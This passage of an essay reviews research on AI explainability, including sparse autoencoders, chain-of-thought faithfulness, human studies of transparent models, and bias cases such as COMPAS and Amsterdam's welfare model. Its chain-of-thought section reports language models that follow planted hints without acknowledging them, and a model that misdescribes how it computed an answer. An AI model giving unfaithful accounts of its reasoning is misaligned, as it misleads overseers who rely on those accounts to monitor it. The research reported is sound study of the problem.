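$d_j$ is the pattern for feature $j$, and $z_j$ is how active the feature is, which is usually zero. Training rewards accurate reconstruction with few active features. Researchers then name each feature by looking at the text that activates it, and have found features for the Golden Gate Bridge and for emotional states. But training does not reward finding the features that the language model itself uses.

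*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested the method on artificial data whose features were known. Each data point was a list of 100 numbers built from a pool of 3,200 features, with about 20 active at a time and some much more common than others. All four types of autoencoder accounted for 71% of the variation in the data, but three recovered only 7–9% of the features and the best recovered 43%. They missed mainly the rare features, which is a serious weakness when looking for unusual faults.

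In real language models nobody knows the true features, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary autoencoders with versions that had key parts fixed at random values or kept close to them. The restricted versions did nearly as well on standard measures:

| Measure | Restricted version | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| How well features can be described in words | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting known concepts | 0.69 | 0.72 |
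| Changing one fact without changing others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

This shows that good scores on these measures are weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the model's own concepts. It doesn't show that the trained features are meaningless, since versions of the autoencoder kept close to random values could still learn something.

Explanations that combine methods can also be unreliable. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared SHAP scores for 116 autoencoder features with the effects of changing those features in the model. The scores correlated with the size of the effects at about 0.26 and had no reliable relationship with their direction. The weights of a simple linear probe predicted direction better, with a correlation of 0.41. Probes can therefore provide evidence about what a model uses, but researchers learned this only by changing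 the features and measuring the effects.

### Written reasoning as an explanation

Many language models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which is known as chain-of-thought reasoning. Anyone can read these steps without special tools, and many researchers treat them as an account of how the model works. Barez and colleagues had a language model classify 1,000 recent papers on the technique, and 21.7% relied on the steps as such an account for a central part of their method or for a safety claim.

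Barez and colleagues argue that written reasoning is a faithful explanation only if it meets four conditions. Each step must affect the answer, the answer must depend on the steps, the steps must include every critical cause, and the reasoning must meet the standards of its field, such as logic or law. The last condition is debatable, since a faithful account of bad reasoning would itself contain bad reasoning. They concede that this condition is not strict.

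Researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from Anthropic, added 36 and 59. Part of the computation used stored patterns, such as the result of adding a number near 36 to a number near 60. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the method taught in schools, adding the digits and carrying the one.

Chen and colleagues (2025) used planted hints to test written reasoning on a larger scale, in an experiment that Young (2026) describes and repeats in *Lie to Me*. A model first answers a multiple-choice question without help, then gets the same question with a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours answer C. If the model switches to C, the hint has probably influenced it, and a judge checks whether the written reasoning mentions the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in only 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

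Young tested 12 models with publicly available weights on 498 questions, with hints that always pointed to a wrong answer. In 10,276 cases the model switched to the hinted answer. Depending on the model, it acknowledged the hint in 39.7% to 89.9% of these cases, and model size made little difference. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged it in 74.8%, almost twice its earlier result. Young suggests the rate rose because the hints were more explicit, the judge used a broader definition, or the model had changed since then.

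The choice of judge had a large effect. Young scored the same responses twice, once with a single language model as judge and once with a keyword search backed by a panel of three other models:

| Hint | Single judge | Keywords and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor favours this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Hidden data contain this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
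| The grading program expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained this answer without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The professor hint has the second-lowest rate in one column and the highest in the other. Much of the gap may come from the keyword search, which counted any mention of a hint, whether or not the reasoning relied on it. The precise percentages therefore mean little, but both methods found many cases where a hint changed the answer and the reasoning did not acknowledge it.

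Readers who see only a model's final answer miss much more than those who also see its reasoning. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a hint had changed the answer. The model acknowledged the hint in its reasoning but not in its answer in 55.4% of these cases, and in neither in 11.8%.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that the hint test treats incomplete reasoning as unfaithful. A few sentences can't include everything that influenced a computation spread over billions of weights. When they replaced reasoning that had failed the hint test with three dots, the answer changed more than 20% of the time in many settings, so the reasoning had mattered. They also found that unmentioned hints acted partly by changing the arguments the model wrote, which then led it to the hinted answer.

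If a model omits the hint only for brevity, it should mention the hint in some of its answers when asked repeatedly. One model had an almost 90% chance of mentioning the professor hint at least once in 16 attempts, while two others stayed below 50%. Extra attempts made little difference for hints in hidden data or visual marks.

Zaman and Srivastava show that leaving out a hint does not make the rest of an explanation's reasoning fake. But a patient who reads only one explanation is not helped if another of the 16 explanations would have mentioned the professor. Fleisher's defence of idealised explanations does not justify the omission either, because it allows an explanation to leave out only what is unimportant, and in these cases the hint decided the answer.

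Written reasoning is more informative when the model needs it to solve the problem. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) repeated an earlier experiment with eleven models, using some hints that revealed the answer only after a calculation. Models that used these hints tended to write out the calculation, where a judge could see it. This applies only to problems too hard for the model to solve without writing. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links this ability to better base models.

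### Faithful but not necessarily useful

Randomisation tests, planted hints and interventions can show that an explanation does not match the model. They are better at finding mismatches than at confirming that an explanation is faithful, because one that passes one test may fail the next. They compare the explanation only with the model, so they do not measure whether the explanation helps anyone.

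Some researchers come closer to measuring usefulness by testing whether an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do next. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) gave a second language model an explanation of one answer and asked it to predict the first model's answer to a related case. The explanations improved the predictions for every model tested, so an explanation can be informative even if it omits some causes. Because a language model may detect things that a person would miss, *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) uses both people and models as predictors.

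Someone who can predict a model's output may not be able to use the model well. For example, a loan officer might learn from an explanation exactly which applicants the network will refuse, but not know which refusals to overrule.

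## Experiments on people who use transparent and opaque models

Advocates of white-box models often assume that people who can see how a model works will follow it when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. Testing this requires experiments that compare the behavior of people who can see inside a model with that of people who cannot.

Experiments on people are rare in research on explainability. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Smith and colleagues (2025) found 18,254 papers with keywords related to explainability or interpretability. Only 253 contained terms that suggested an evaluation with people, and 128 of those, or 0.7% of the total, reported one. The search terms may have missed some studies, and some of the papers may not have claimed to help people understand anything. But even if the true share were ten times as high,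 more than nine in ten papers would report no study of people.

### Reading tables, trees and rules

The most direct way to measure readability is to show people a model and ask questions they can answer only by reading it. *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule* (Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues, 2011) compared decision trees, two kinds of written rules, and decision tables, which list every combination of conditions with its outcome. People answered faster, more accurately and more confidently with the tables, and also voted them easiest to use. According to a summary in *Comprehensibility of Classification Trees* (Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues, 2014), larger models led to slower, less accurate and less confident answers. Checking whether a model agreed with a general statement was also much harder than using it to classify one case.

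All the participants were business students who had never used any of these formats, so people with experience of trees might do better with trees. Still, the result shows that readability depends partly on layout. The bank's short loan tree could become a table with 12 columns (three levels of defaults, two levels of income, and with or without a steady job) without changing any decision. Benchmarks that score readability by counting a model's parts can't measure how such a change affects readers.

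Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2016), in *What makes classification trees comprehensible?*, then studied trees in more detail. They asked 69 people, all computer science students, researchers or other IT specialists, up to 98 questions about small trees that sort animals into classes such as mammals and insects. The trees had between 3 and 11 end points. Four kinds of question had right and wrong answers:

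| Task | Average time per question | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Classify an animal | 17.8 seconds | 97.6% |
| Say which traits must change, and which must stay, for the animal to land in another class | 27.3 seconds | 87.7% |
| Check whether the tree agrees with a statement | 15.9 seconds | 96.0% |
| Find a trait that is unusual within a class | 25.9 seconds | 72.8% |

The second task is close to what a refused loan applicant has to do. Data-mining experts got 96% of these questions right, but students who had taken at least an introductory course in the subject got only 83%. The gap was wider on unusual traits, where experts got 89% and students 64%. People can therefore make almost error-free predictions with a very small tree and still make mistakes about what would change a prediction.

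Trees with more end points slowed people down, but how far down the tree they had to read to find the answer mattered most. In the classification task, reading further made people significantly slower in 13 of 18 comparisons, but not less accurate. When people rated whole trees, their ratings had a correlation of 0.97 with the number of end points across 11 trees. Both results fit Lipton's distinction between the size of a model and the work needed for a single prediction.

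On a scale from −3 to 3, people also rated a tree with meaningful names 1.54 points more comprehensible than the same tree with meaningless ones, as one would expect from the scorecard with anonymous inputs. That figure reflects only their opinions, since Piltaver and colleagues did not time anyone reading the tree with meaningless names.

### Estimating apartment prices

Someone can read a model correctly and still make poor decisions with it. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues measured both abilities in four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online in the United States. The participants used a linear model to help them estimate the sale prices of apartments in one New York neighbourhood.

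In the first experiment, the researchers randomly assigned 1,250 people to five groups. Four groups had a model. It used either two inputs (the number of bathrooms and the floor area) or eight, and its weights were either shown or hidden. The fifth group had no model. Everyone saw the same apartments and the same eight facts about each. The two-input and eight-input models gave identical rounded predictions for all but one apartment, so nearly all differences between the groups with a model had to come from how the model looked.

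After ten practice rounds, each participant assessed 12 more apartments. For each one, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then estimated the price themselves. For example, a participant might guess that the model will predict $1.0 million, see that it predicts $1.2 million, and then estimate $1.1 million. Their error in simulating the model is $200,000, and their estimate deviates from the model's by $100,000.

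People who saw the weights of the two-input model were the best at predicting its output. They only had to count $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, then add a fixed amount. But they did not follow the model's predictions any more closely than people who used the eight-input model with hidden weights. Following more closely would have improved their estimates for ordinary apartments, where the model was more accurate than the people using it. People with either model still made better estimates than people with none.

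The last two apartments tested whether people would follow the model when it was wrong. The model added $350,000 per bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so it greatly overpriced an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. All the groups with a model overestimated prices compared with the group without one, but people who could see the model's weights stayed closer to its inflated prediction than people who could not.

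The result was less clear for the other trap, a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms. People who could see the model's weights gave estimates further from the true price than people who could not, but the groups did not differ significantly in how closely they followed the model. People without a model gave the most accurate estimates.

Participants who used the transparent model could see the weight that caused its mistake. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had found this flaw by reading the model's weights and noticing that the one for bathrooms was too high. They then designed apartments that the model would misprice, and they remark that this would have been harder with a black box. Transparency therefore helped researchers who were looking for a flaw in the model, but not participants who were trying to price an apartment.

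### Why visible weights made a mistake harder to correct

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the display of weights overloaded people with numbers, so that they failed to notice the odd combination of rooms. They also considered anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen. A participant who had correctly worked out that the model would give a very high price still had that price on the screen when making their own estimate. Three further experiments, each with new participants, helped to narrow down the cause:

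| Experiment | People | What changed | Did visible weights make people worse at correcting the three-bathroom price? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | | Yes |
| 2 | 750 | Prices divided by ten, to match typical US prices | Yes |
| 3 | 1,000 | People made their own estimates before hearing of the model | No significant difference |
| 4, without a warning | 397 | People no longer guessed the model's prediction | Yes |
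| 4, with a warning | 403 | As above, plus a message that the apartment was unusual | No significant difference |

The second experiment ruled out the possibility that New York's high prices had simply confused people from elsewhere. In the third, people priced all 12 apartments on their own and later saw each estimate next to the model's prediction. They may have been more willing to doubt the model because they had already thought about a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms.

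The third experiment also measured how far people moved towards the model's advice:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{|u_2 - u_1|}{|m - u_1|}$$

Here $u_1$ is the person's first estimate, $m$ the model's prediction and $u_2$ the final estimate. Someone who moves from $800,000 to $900,000 after the model predicts $1.2 million has moved a quarter of the way to the prediction, so the weight is 0.25. The weight was about the same for the clear two-input model and the hidden eight-input model. Telling people that the hidden model's predictions came from a human expert also made no difference.

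In the fourth experiment, people didn't have to guess the model's prediction, so they couldn't anchor on their guess. Those who could see the model's weights still did worse, so this anchoring can't be the whole explanation. The disadvantage essentially disappeared when a message in red told people that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms and asked them to take this into account.

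This result fits the idea of information overload but does not prove it, because such a message would help people who had overlooked the bathrooms for any reason. It might also help people who had noticed them but found the price convincing because they could see how it was calculated. In either case, a bank that shows its staff a model's weights would benefit from flagging unusual applicants too. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues also suggest hiding the weights until a user asks for them, but they did not test this.

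The eight-input model with visible weights was the least helpful display. In the first two experiments, people who had it were the worst at simulating the model, strayed furthest from its predictions on ordinary apartments and made the least accurate estimates. The researchers noticed this pattern only afterwards, so it is weaker evidence than the tests they had planned. But it suggests that even an eight-line white-box model can be too long to be useful to a layperson.

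### Predicting bike rentals

The apartment experiments used a plain linear model. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues, 2025) used a generalized additive model, which gives each input its own curve. Its 280 participants predicted how many bikes a rental scheme would hire out in a given hour, based on the weather, the time and the type of day. Half of them saw charts of the model's six curves before they started. Everyone could earn a bonus of up to £5 for accuracy.

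The researchers also varied how much control people had. One group had to choose at the start between using all 20 of the model's predictions unchanged and working without the model. Another group had the same choice but could change each prediction by up to 50 bikes. The last group saw every prediction and could change it freely. The table gives the average error in bikes; the model's average error was about 80.

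| What people could do with the predictions | White-box model | Black-box model |
|---|---|---|
| Use them unchanged or not at all | 121.6 | 137.0 |
| Change them by up to 50, or not use them | 105.8 | 113.4 |
| Change them freely | 96.6 | 102.7 |
| All participants | 108.75 | 115.90 |

People who had seen the charts did slightly better at every level of control, but the overall difference was not significant. If the charts had no effect, chance would produce a gap this large in their favour about one time in nine. Bohlen and colleagues calculate that they would have needed roughly 2,000 participants to detect such a small effect reliably. The charts may therefore help a little, but a large benefit is unlikely. People saw the charts only once, and nobody measured whether they studied them.

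Control over the model's predictions made a clearer difference. When people could adjust the predictions by up to 50 bikes, 73.9% chose to use the model, compared with 51.1% when they could not adjust them. The average error fell from 128.3 with no control to 109.5 with limited control and 100.0 with full control. Some of that improvement came about because people who turned the model down never saw its predictions, whereas people with full control always did. Only 68 of the 280 participants were more accurate than the model, and 67 of them had seen its predictions.

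People were about as likely to choose to use the model with the charts (63.9%) as without them (60.2%). With so few participants, the true difference could plausibly be anything from 11 points in the black box's favour to 18 points in the white box's. Hatherley and colleagues argue that a less accurate model can be better for patients if doctors are more willing to act on it. The experiment did not find an effect large enough to support this argument, but it does not rule one out, and its participants were not doctors.

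### Trust in questionnaires and in decisions

Many researchers ask people how much they trust a model instead of observing how they use it. *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) combined 90 studies and found an average correlation of about 0.2 between explainability and trust. If half of all users received an explanation and half of all users trusted the system, this correlation would mean that 60% of those with an explanation trusted the system, compared with 40% of those without.

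The direction of this result is more certain than its size. Results varied widely across the studies, and Atf and Lewis attribute about 78% of that variation to real differences between the studies rather than chance. The average is therefore a poor guide to any particular explanation. Atf and Lewis also call the correlation "moderate" in some places and "weak" in others, and give two very different test statistics for it (17.1 and 7.7). Sixty of the studies measured trust with questionnaires, and the other 30 used methods such as interviews and observation.

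A precise measure of trust would not show whether people made better decisions, because a person can trust a model that is wrong. Questionnaire answers also may not match behaviour. In the first apartment experiment, people rated their confidence in the clear two-input model a quarter of a point higher on a five-point scale than their confidence in the hidden eight-input one, but they followed both equally closely. The second experiment found no significant difference in stated confidence.

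Studies of reliance measure how often people follow a model's advice when it is right, and how often they follow it when it is wrong, which is called over-reliance. A good explanation should lead people to follow correct advice more often without increasing over-reliance.

Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, asked 283 people to predict whether each of 15 university students would graduate or drop out. Participants made a choice, saw an AI system's suggestion and then chose again. Some received no explanation. Others saw how much each fact about the student had counted towards the suggestion, shown through highlighted data, a bar chart or written text.

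Participants were right 65.5% of the time on their own and 72.3% after seeing the AI's suggestions. The suggestions were right for 11 of the 15 students (73%), so anyone who accepted all of them would have done at least as well. The improvement therefore doesn't show that participants had learned to judge the AI.

When the AI disagreed with their first choice, people switched to its answer 48% of the time if it was right and 34% if it was wrong, so they could tell good advice from bad to some extent. Written explanations were the most persuasive. Among people with no experience of AI, they led 77% to switch when the AI was right and 73% when it was wrong, so the explanations gave them almost no help in telling right answers from wrong ones. Spillner and colleagues looked for these patterns after collecting the data, and the figures for subgroups are based on few cases.

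Many participants had barely read the explanations. The researchers hid an instruction in one of them to pick the wrong answer as an attention check, and 87% of those shown it did not follow it. All of them had already chosen the right answer and the AI agreed, so they had little reason to read on. Participants generally spent about half as long on a suggestion when it matched their first choice. An explanation is therefore least likely to reveal a mistake when the user has made the same one as the AI.

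More engaging explanations do not necessarily solve the problem. In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025) had 306 people decide whether loan applicants were creditworthy, based on 11 facts about each. Some could explore the AI's advice on a dashboard with several kinds of explanation, including SHAP values and the smallest change that would reverse the prediction. Others could get such explanations by chatting with an assistant.

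The chat somewhat improved people's understanding of the system and their trust in it, compared with the dashboard. But users of both relied too much on wrong advice, especially when the chat ran on a large language model. He and colleagues suspect an illusion of explanatory depth, in which people overestimate how well they understand something after hearing it explained. A bank that judged the chat by a questionnaire would probably consider it a success, even if its loan officers were approving more bad loans.

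### Lay participants, short tasks and low stakes

Researchers in the apartment and bike experiments chose at random which participants saw inside the model, so the differences between groups are good evidence of cause and effect. It is less clear how far the results apply to professionals. Bohlen's participants spent about 20 minutes on the study, while a loan officer might use the same scorecard for years and learn where it goes wrong.

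Expertise sometimes changed the results. In Piltaver's survey, experts were much better than students at working out what would change a tree's answer. In the study of university students, those with experience of AI followed wrong advice less often than others (32% against 40%). But they also followed correct advice slightly less often (47% against 51%), so they may simply have been more sceptical of advice in general.

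Spillner and colleagues cite Buçinca and colleagues, who found that neither people's results on simplified test tasks nor their own ratings of a system predicted how well they made actual decisions with it. The apartment experiments fit this finding, since people who were best at simulating the model did not make better use of it.

Johnson (2026), in *Raising the Stakes*, tested whether people check a model's advice more carefully when more depends on it. In the study, 52 people diagnosed a made-up bone disease in X-rays of cartoon creatures. An AI system gave them advice without any explanation, and it was right in 28 of 40 cases. One group read that the disease was mild and could earn a bonus of £1.50. The other read that it was life-threatening and could earn £4.50.

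The group with higher stakes took longer over each diagnosis but followed wrong advice more often. When their first answer was right and the AI was wrong, people in that group typically kept their answer 33% of the time, compared with 42% in the other group, a difference just short of significance. The two groups answered the trust questionnaire similarly. The experiment is small, and a few pounds are not comparable to a patient's life. But it doesn't support the hope that low stakes cause over-reliance and that it would disappear in a hospital or a bank.

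## Case reports of bias found and missed

Advocates of white-box models often say that nobody can find bias in a model without seeing inside it. Four well-documented cases can be used to check this claim, because we know who found each fault and what information they had. Some of the faults were predictions made for the wrong reasons, and others were unequal results for different groups.

### Asthma and pneumonia

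In the mid-1990s, a large research project trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that the most accurate models were neural networks. On one dataset, they ranked a patient who died as higher risk than one who survived 86% of the time, compared with 77% for logistic regression. The project also tried a less accurate program that learned if-then rules, and one of its rules was that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia.

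According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the project's doctors thought the pattern was probably real. They considered asthma a serious risk factor, so hospitals usually admitted pneumonia patients with asthma at once, often straight to intensive care. The treatment worked so well that these patients died less often than other pneumonia patients.

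The rule therefore described past outcomes correctly, but using it to guide treatment would have been dangerous. Suppose that 5% of asthma patients die when they get intensive care and 25% would die at home. A model trained on hospital records would estimate their risk of death at 5%, well below the average of about 11%. If a hospital sent 1,000 such patients home as low-risk cases, 250 of them would die instead of 50.

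A test score would not have revealed the problem. Researchers test a model on patients held back from the same records, and the asthma patients among them had also received intensive care. A prediction of 5% would therefore look accurate, and correcting it to 25% would make the score worse. In a later talk, *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (2022), Caruana said the uncorrected model was a good model for health insurers but needed repair before anyone used it to decide on treatment.

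The project's researchers assumed that the neural networks had also learned the asthma pattern. They knew several ways to remove it, such as retraining without asthma patients, but they rejected the networks because they might have learned similar patterns that nobody knew about, perhaps for pregnant women. The researchers chose logistic regression, where they could change the weight for asthma from negative to positive or zero.

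Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a generalized additive model, with added terms for some pairs of inputs, on 9,847 patients from the project and tested it on another 4,352. It was slightly more accurate than boosted trees, random forests and logistic regression, but it also learned that asthma lowers the risk. Users can repair such a model by deleting the asthma term or changing it so that asthma raises the risk. It is hard to decide how large the increase should be, because the records include few asthma patients who went without intensive treatment. Retraining without the asthma input might not work, because the model could learn the same effect from related inputs such as wheezing.

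The new model also treated chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain as signs of lower risk. Caruana and colleagues suspect the cause is again earlier and more aggressive care. Researchers on the original project had not noticed either pattern, although they had readable models too. The heart rate curve also led to the discovery that no patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120, apparently because hospitals had entered every normal rate as zero.

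The researchers found the asthma problem by reading a different model trained on the same records, and this was enough to make them distrust the neural networks. A doctor who suspected the problem could also have tested a network by entering the same patient twice, with and without asthma. The readable rule was useful because it led the team to ask about asthma in the first place.

Reading a model to find bias becomes less effective as the model grows. The pneumonia model has 56 terms, which a doctor could check in an afternoon. Caruana and colleagues also built a hospital readmission model with more than 4,000 terms. They showed the six most important terms for each of three patients instead of trying to examine the whole model. A term as misleading as the one for asthma could easily go unnoticed in a model that size.

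### COMPAS and the journalists

The news organisation ProPublica tested COMPAS scores for racial bias in Broward County, Florida, although Northpointe, now called equivant, keeps the formula secret. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains that its journalists used a public records request to get the scores of all 18,610 people assessed in 2013 and 2014. They kept the 11,757 people assessed before trial and matched them by name and date of birth to public criminal records. In a random sample of 400 cases, 3.75% of the matches were wrong.

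COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10. ProPublica counted scores of 5 or more as higher risk, and counted people as reoffenders if police arrested them for a new offence within two years. For the 6,150 Black and white defendants with enough follow-up, it found:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Rated higher risk, among people who did not reoffend | 805 of 1,795 (45%) | 349 of 1,488 (23%) |
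| Rated low risk, among people who reoffended | 532 of 1,901 (28%) | 461 of 966 (48%) |
| Reoffended, among people rated higher risk | 1,369 of 2,174 (63%) | 505 of 854 (59%) |

The first two rows are ProPublica's main evidence of bias. The third shows that a higher-risk rating meant roughly the same for both groups. Northpointe rejected the accusation using its own definition of fairness. Both sides could calculate their figures from scores and arrests alone, so the dispute did not depend on access to the formula.

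ProPublica also examined whether race itself affected the scores. It fitted a regression that used race, age, gender, earlier offences and later reoffending to predict who would get a higher-risk score. It reported that, with the other factors held constant, Black defendants were 45% more likely than white defendants to get such a score.

### What COMPAS might compute

Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) object in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction* that ProPublica's regression is not the formula COMPAS uses, so a large weight on race in the regression does not prove that race matters in COMPAS. Their main evidence concerns age. Northpointe's guide for practitioners describes the violence score as a weighted sum that includes age. If that description were exact, the lowest scores at each age should fall along a straight line, because they belong to people with no earlier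 arrests or other risk factors.

In a 2018 draft, Rudin, Wang and Coker estimated that the general score falls with age, but more slowly at older ages. It drops by 0.056 points per year up to age 33, by 0.032 per year from 33 to 50, and by 0.021 per year after that. By this estimate, a 26-year-old scores about 0.74 points higher than a 44-year-old with the same record, on a scale from roughly −3 to 1.

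ProPublica's regression sorted people into three age groups, so the draft is not quite right to describe it as linear in age. The 26-year-old and the 44-year-old would both be in the middle group. Grouping ages this way could still cause the problem Rudin and colleagues describe. The median age at assessment was 27 for Black defendants and 33 for white defendants. If Black defendants were also younger within the middle group, the regression could attribute an effect of age to race.

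Rudin and colleagues subtracted the estimated effect of age from each COMPAS score and tried to predict what was left. Adding race to their best model reduced its typical error only from 0.520 to 0.506. They conclude that COMPAS depends weakly on race, if at all, once one accounts for age and criminal history. This evidence is suggestive but far from proof, because they had none of the 12 questionnaire items on work and education and their models explained little of what was left. They also acknowledge that outsiders cannot verify their hypotheses.

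*Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (2020), a reply to critics, quotes Northpointe as saying the formula in its guide was informal and left out any transformations of the variables. Outsiders had therefore spent years analysing a formula that may have differed from the real one. Northpointe could have resolved most of this uncertainty by publishing the calculation.

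Rudin and colleagues say they could identify the flaws in ProPublica's analysis only because it had published its data and code. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) used the same data to find another mistake. ProPublica had kept some reoffenders whose scores were too recent for two years of follow-up, but had removed non-reoffenders with equally recent scores. This inflated the overall reoffending rate but had little effect on the error rates in the first two rows of the table.

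### A three-rule list with the same inequality

Those error rates do not show that COMPAS uses race. In their draft, Rudin and colleagues tested a one-rule model that predicts an arrest for everyone aged 24 or under and nobody else. Among people who were not arrested again, it wrongly flagged Black defendants about ten percentage points more often than white defendants. The gap for COMPAS was 21 points, so age alone can produce a gap about half as large.

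The three-rule list described earlier makes about as many mistakes of each kind as COMPAS on the Broward data. Rudin reports that a program found the list in under a minute. Rudin and colleagues also report that a very simple model based on age and prior offences has racial gaps as large as those of COMPAS. Replacing COMPAS with such a model would make a court's risk scores more transparent without reducing the racial gaps.

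The three-rule list would let people argue about something specific, such as whether a judge should treat a 19-year-old man as high-risk because of his age. Rudin and colleagues value the list because anyone can see what it computes and criticise it, but they do not recommend that courts adopt it.

### Mistakes on the form

Secrecy matters more when someone needs to check an individual score. The earlier estimate that 73% of forms contain a mistake overstates the risk to the scores. It was based on 130 entries and an assumed error rate of 1%. equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances* points out that most of the 137 questionnaire items concern a person's needs and do not count towards the risk score. Rudin and colleagues accept that the violence score uses at most 26 of them. With 26 entries, the same calculation gives 23%, and some of those mistakes would be too small to change a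 score.

Rudin and colleagues describe the case of Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner who noticed an error on his COMPAS form after being denied parole. He could not get the decision changed because he had no way to show that the error had affected his score. With a published scorecard, he could have added up the points again himself. In the Loomis case of 2016, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to keep using COMPAS despite objections to its secrecy.

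A transparent score prevents such mistakes only if someone checks it. In California, staff using a very simple scoring system entered a defendant's criminal history incorrectly. A court released him before trial, and he killed a bystander.

### Health needs measured by cost

*Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care. The algorithm did not take race as an input. The researchers compared its scores with the medical records of patients at a large hospital and found that Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the score where the hospital automatically offered extra care, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients.

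They traced the gap to what the algorithm predicted, future health-care costs. Health systems spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, partly because Black patients had worse access to care. Suppose two patients are equally ill, but one will cost $10,000 next year and the other, who finds it harder to see a doctor, will cost $8,000. An algorithm that predicts both costs perfectly will put the second patient lower on the list for help.

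As with asthma, the usual test of comparing predictions with actual outcomes would have missed the fault, because the algorithm predicted costs about equally well for both groups. The researchers found the bias by comparing the scores with patients' health instead. They estimated that removing the gap would raise the share of Black patients among those automatically offered extra care from 17.7% to 46.5%.

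To explain the gap, the researchers needed to know that the algorithm predicted costs, but not how it weighted its inputs. A developer can disclose what an algorithm predicts in one sentence, without revealing the model. A white-box version might even have reassured people, because they would have seen that race was not an input and that past illness and treatment had sensible weights. The repair also required changing what the algorithm predicted. When the researchers worked with the developer on a version that predicted a combination of health and cost, the excess illness among Black patients with the same score fell by 84%.

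### Amsterdam's readable fraud model

Amsterdam's welfare department started designing Smart Check in 2019 to choose which benefit applications should go to its investigators, who could demand bank statements or visit applicants at home. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, an account of an audit by investigative journalists, confirms that the model was an explainable boosting machine. It used 15 facts about each applicant and flagged anyone with a score above 0.56.

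Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) adds that these facts included assets, earlier benefits and the number of registered addresses. The city left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. It trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, then tried it on recent applications without any consequences for the applicants. Staff checked the flagged cases to see which ones deserved an investigation. For the first version of the model, Lighthouse Reports gives these figures:

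| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The city chose the measure in the second row because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. By that measure, non-Dutch applicants were about 30% more likely than Dutch applicants to be wrongly flagged. Applicants with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one, and men were 14% more likely than women. By the measure in the fourth row, Dutch applicants fared worse than non-Dutch applicants, because a flag was more often wrong for them.

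To correct the bias, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. Among cases that had deserved investigation, it gave less weight to applicants with a non-Western nationality and more to those with a Western one. Among the other cases it did the reverse. On the trial data, this removed most of the difference between the two groups.

In mid-2023 the city ran almost 1,600 real applications through the model in a pilot. The model now wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. It also flagged more people than the city had intended and was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation. The project manager wanted about a year for more testing, but in November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the project. He later told the council he would have found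 such a biased algorithm hard to justify.

Some of the reversal could be chance. For example, if the pilot had covered 800 men and 800 women and the model had wrongly flagged 120 men and 146 women, about 22% more, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in twelve. The city could still reasonably stop, because it had promised a fairer and more accurate system and the pilot hadn't shown the system to be either.

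The model was readable, but its auditors still had to measure outcomes. Lighthouse Reports had the code and documentation but realised that it needed data on real applicants to check the city's claims about fairness. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing that data, so the city ran the journalists' tests itself and returned totals for eight demographic groups. The journalists had to trust these totals, and the city could not exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results.

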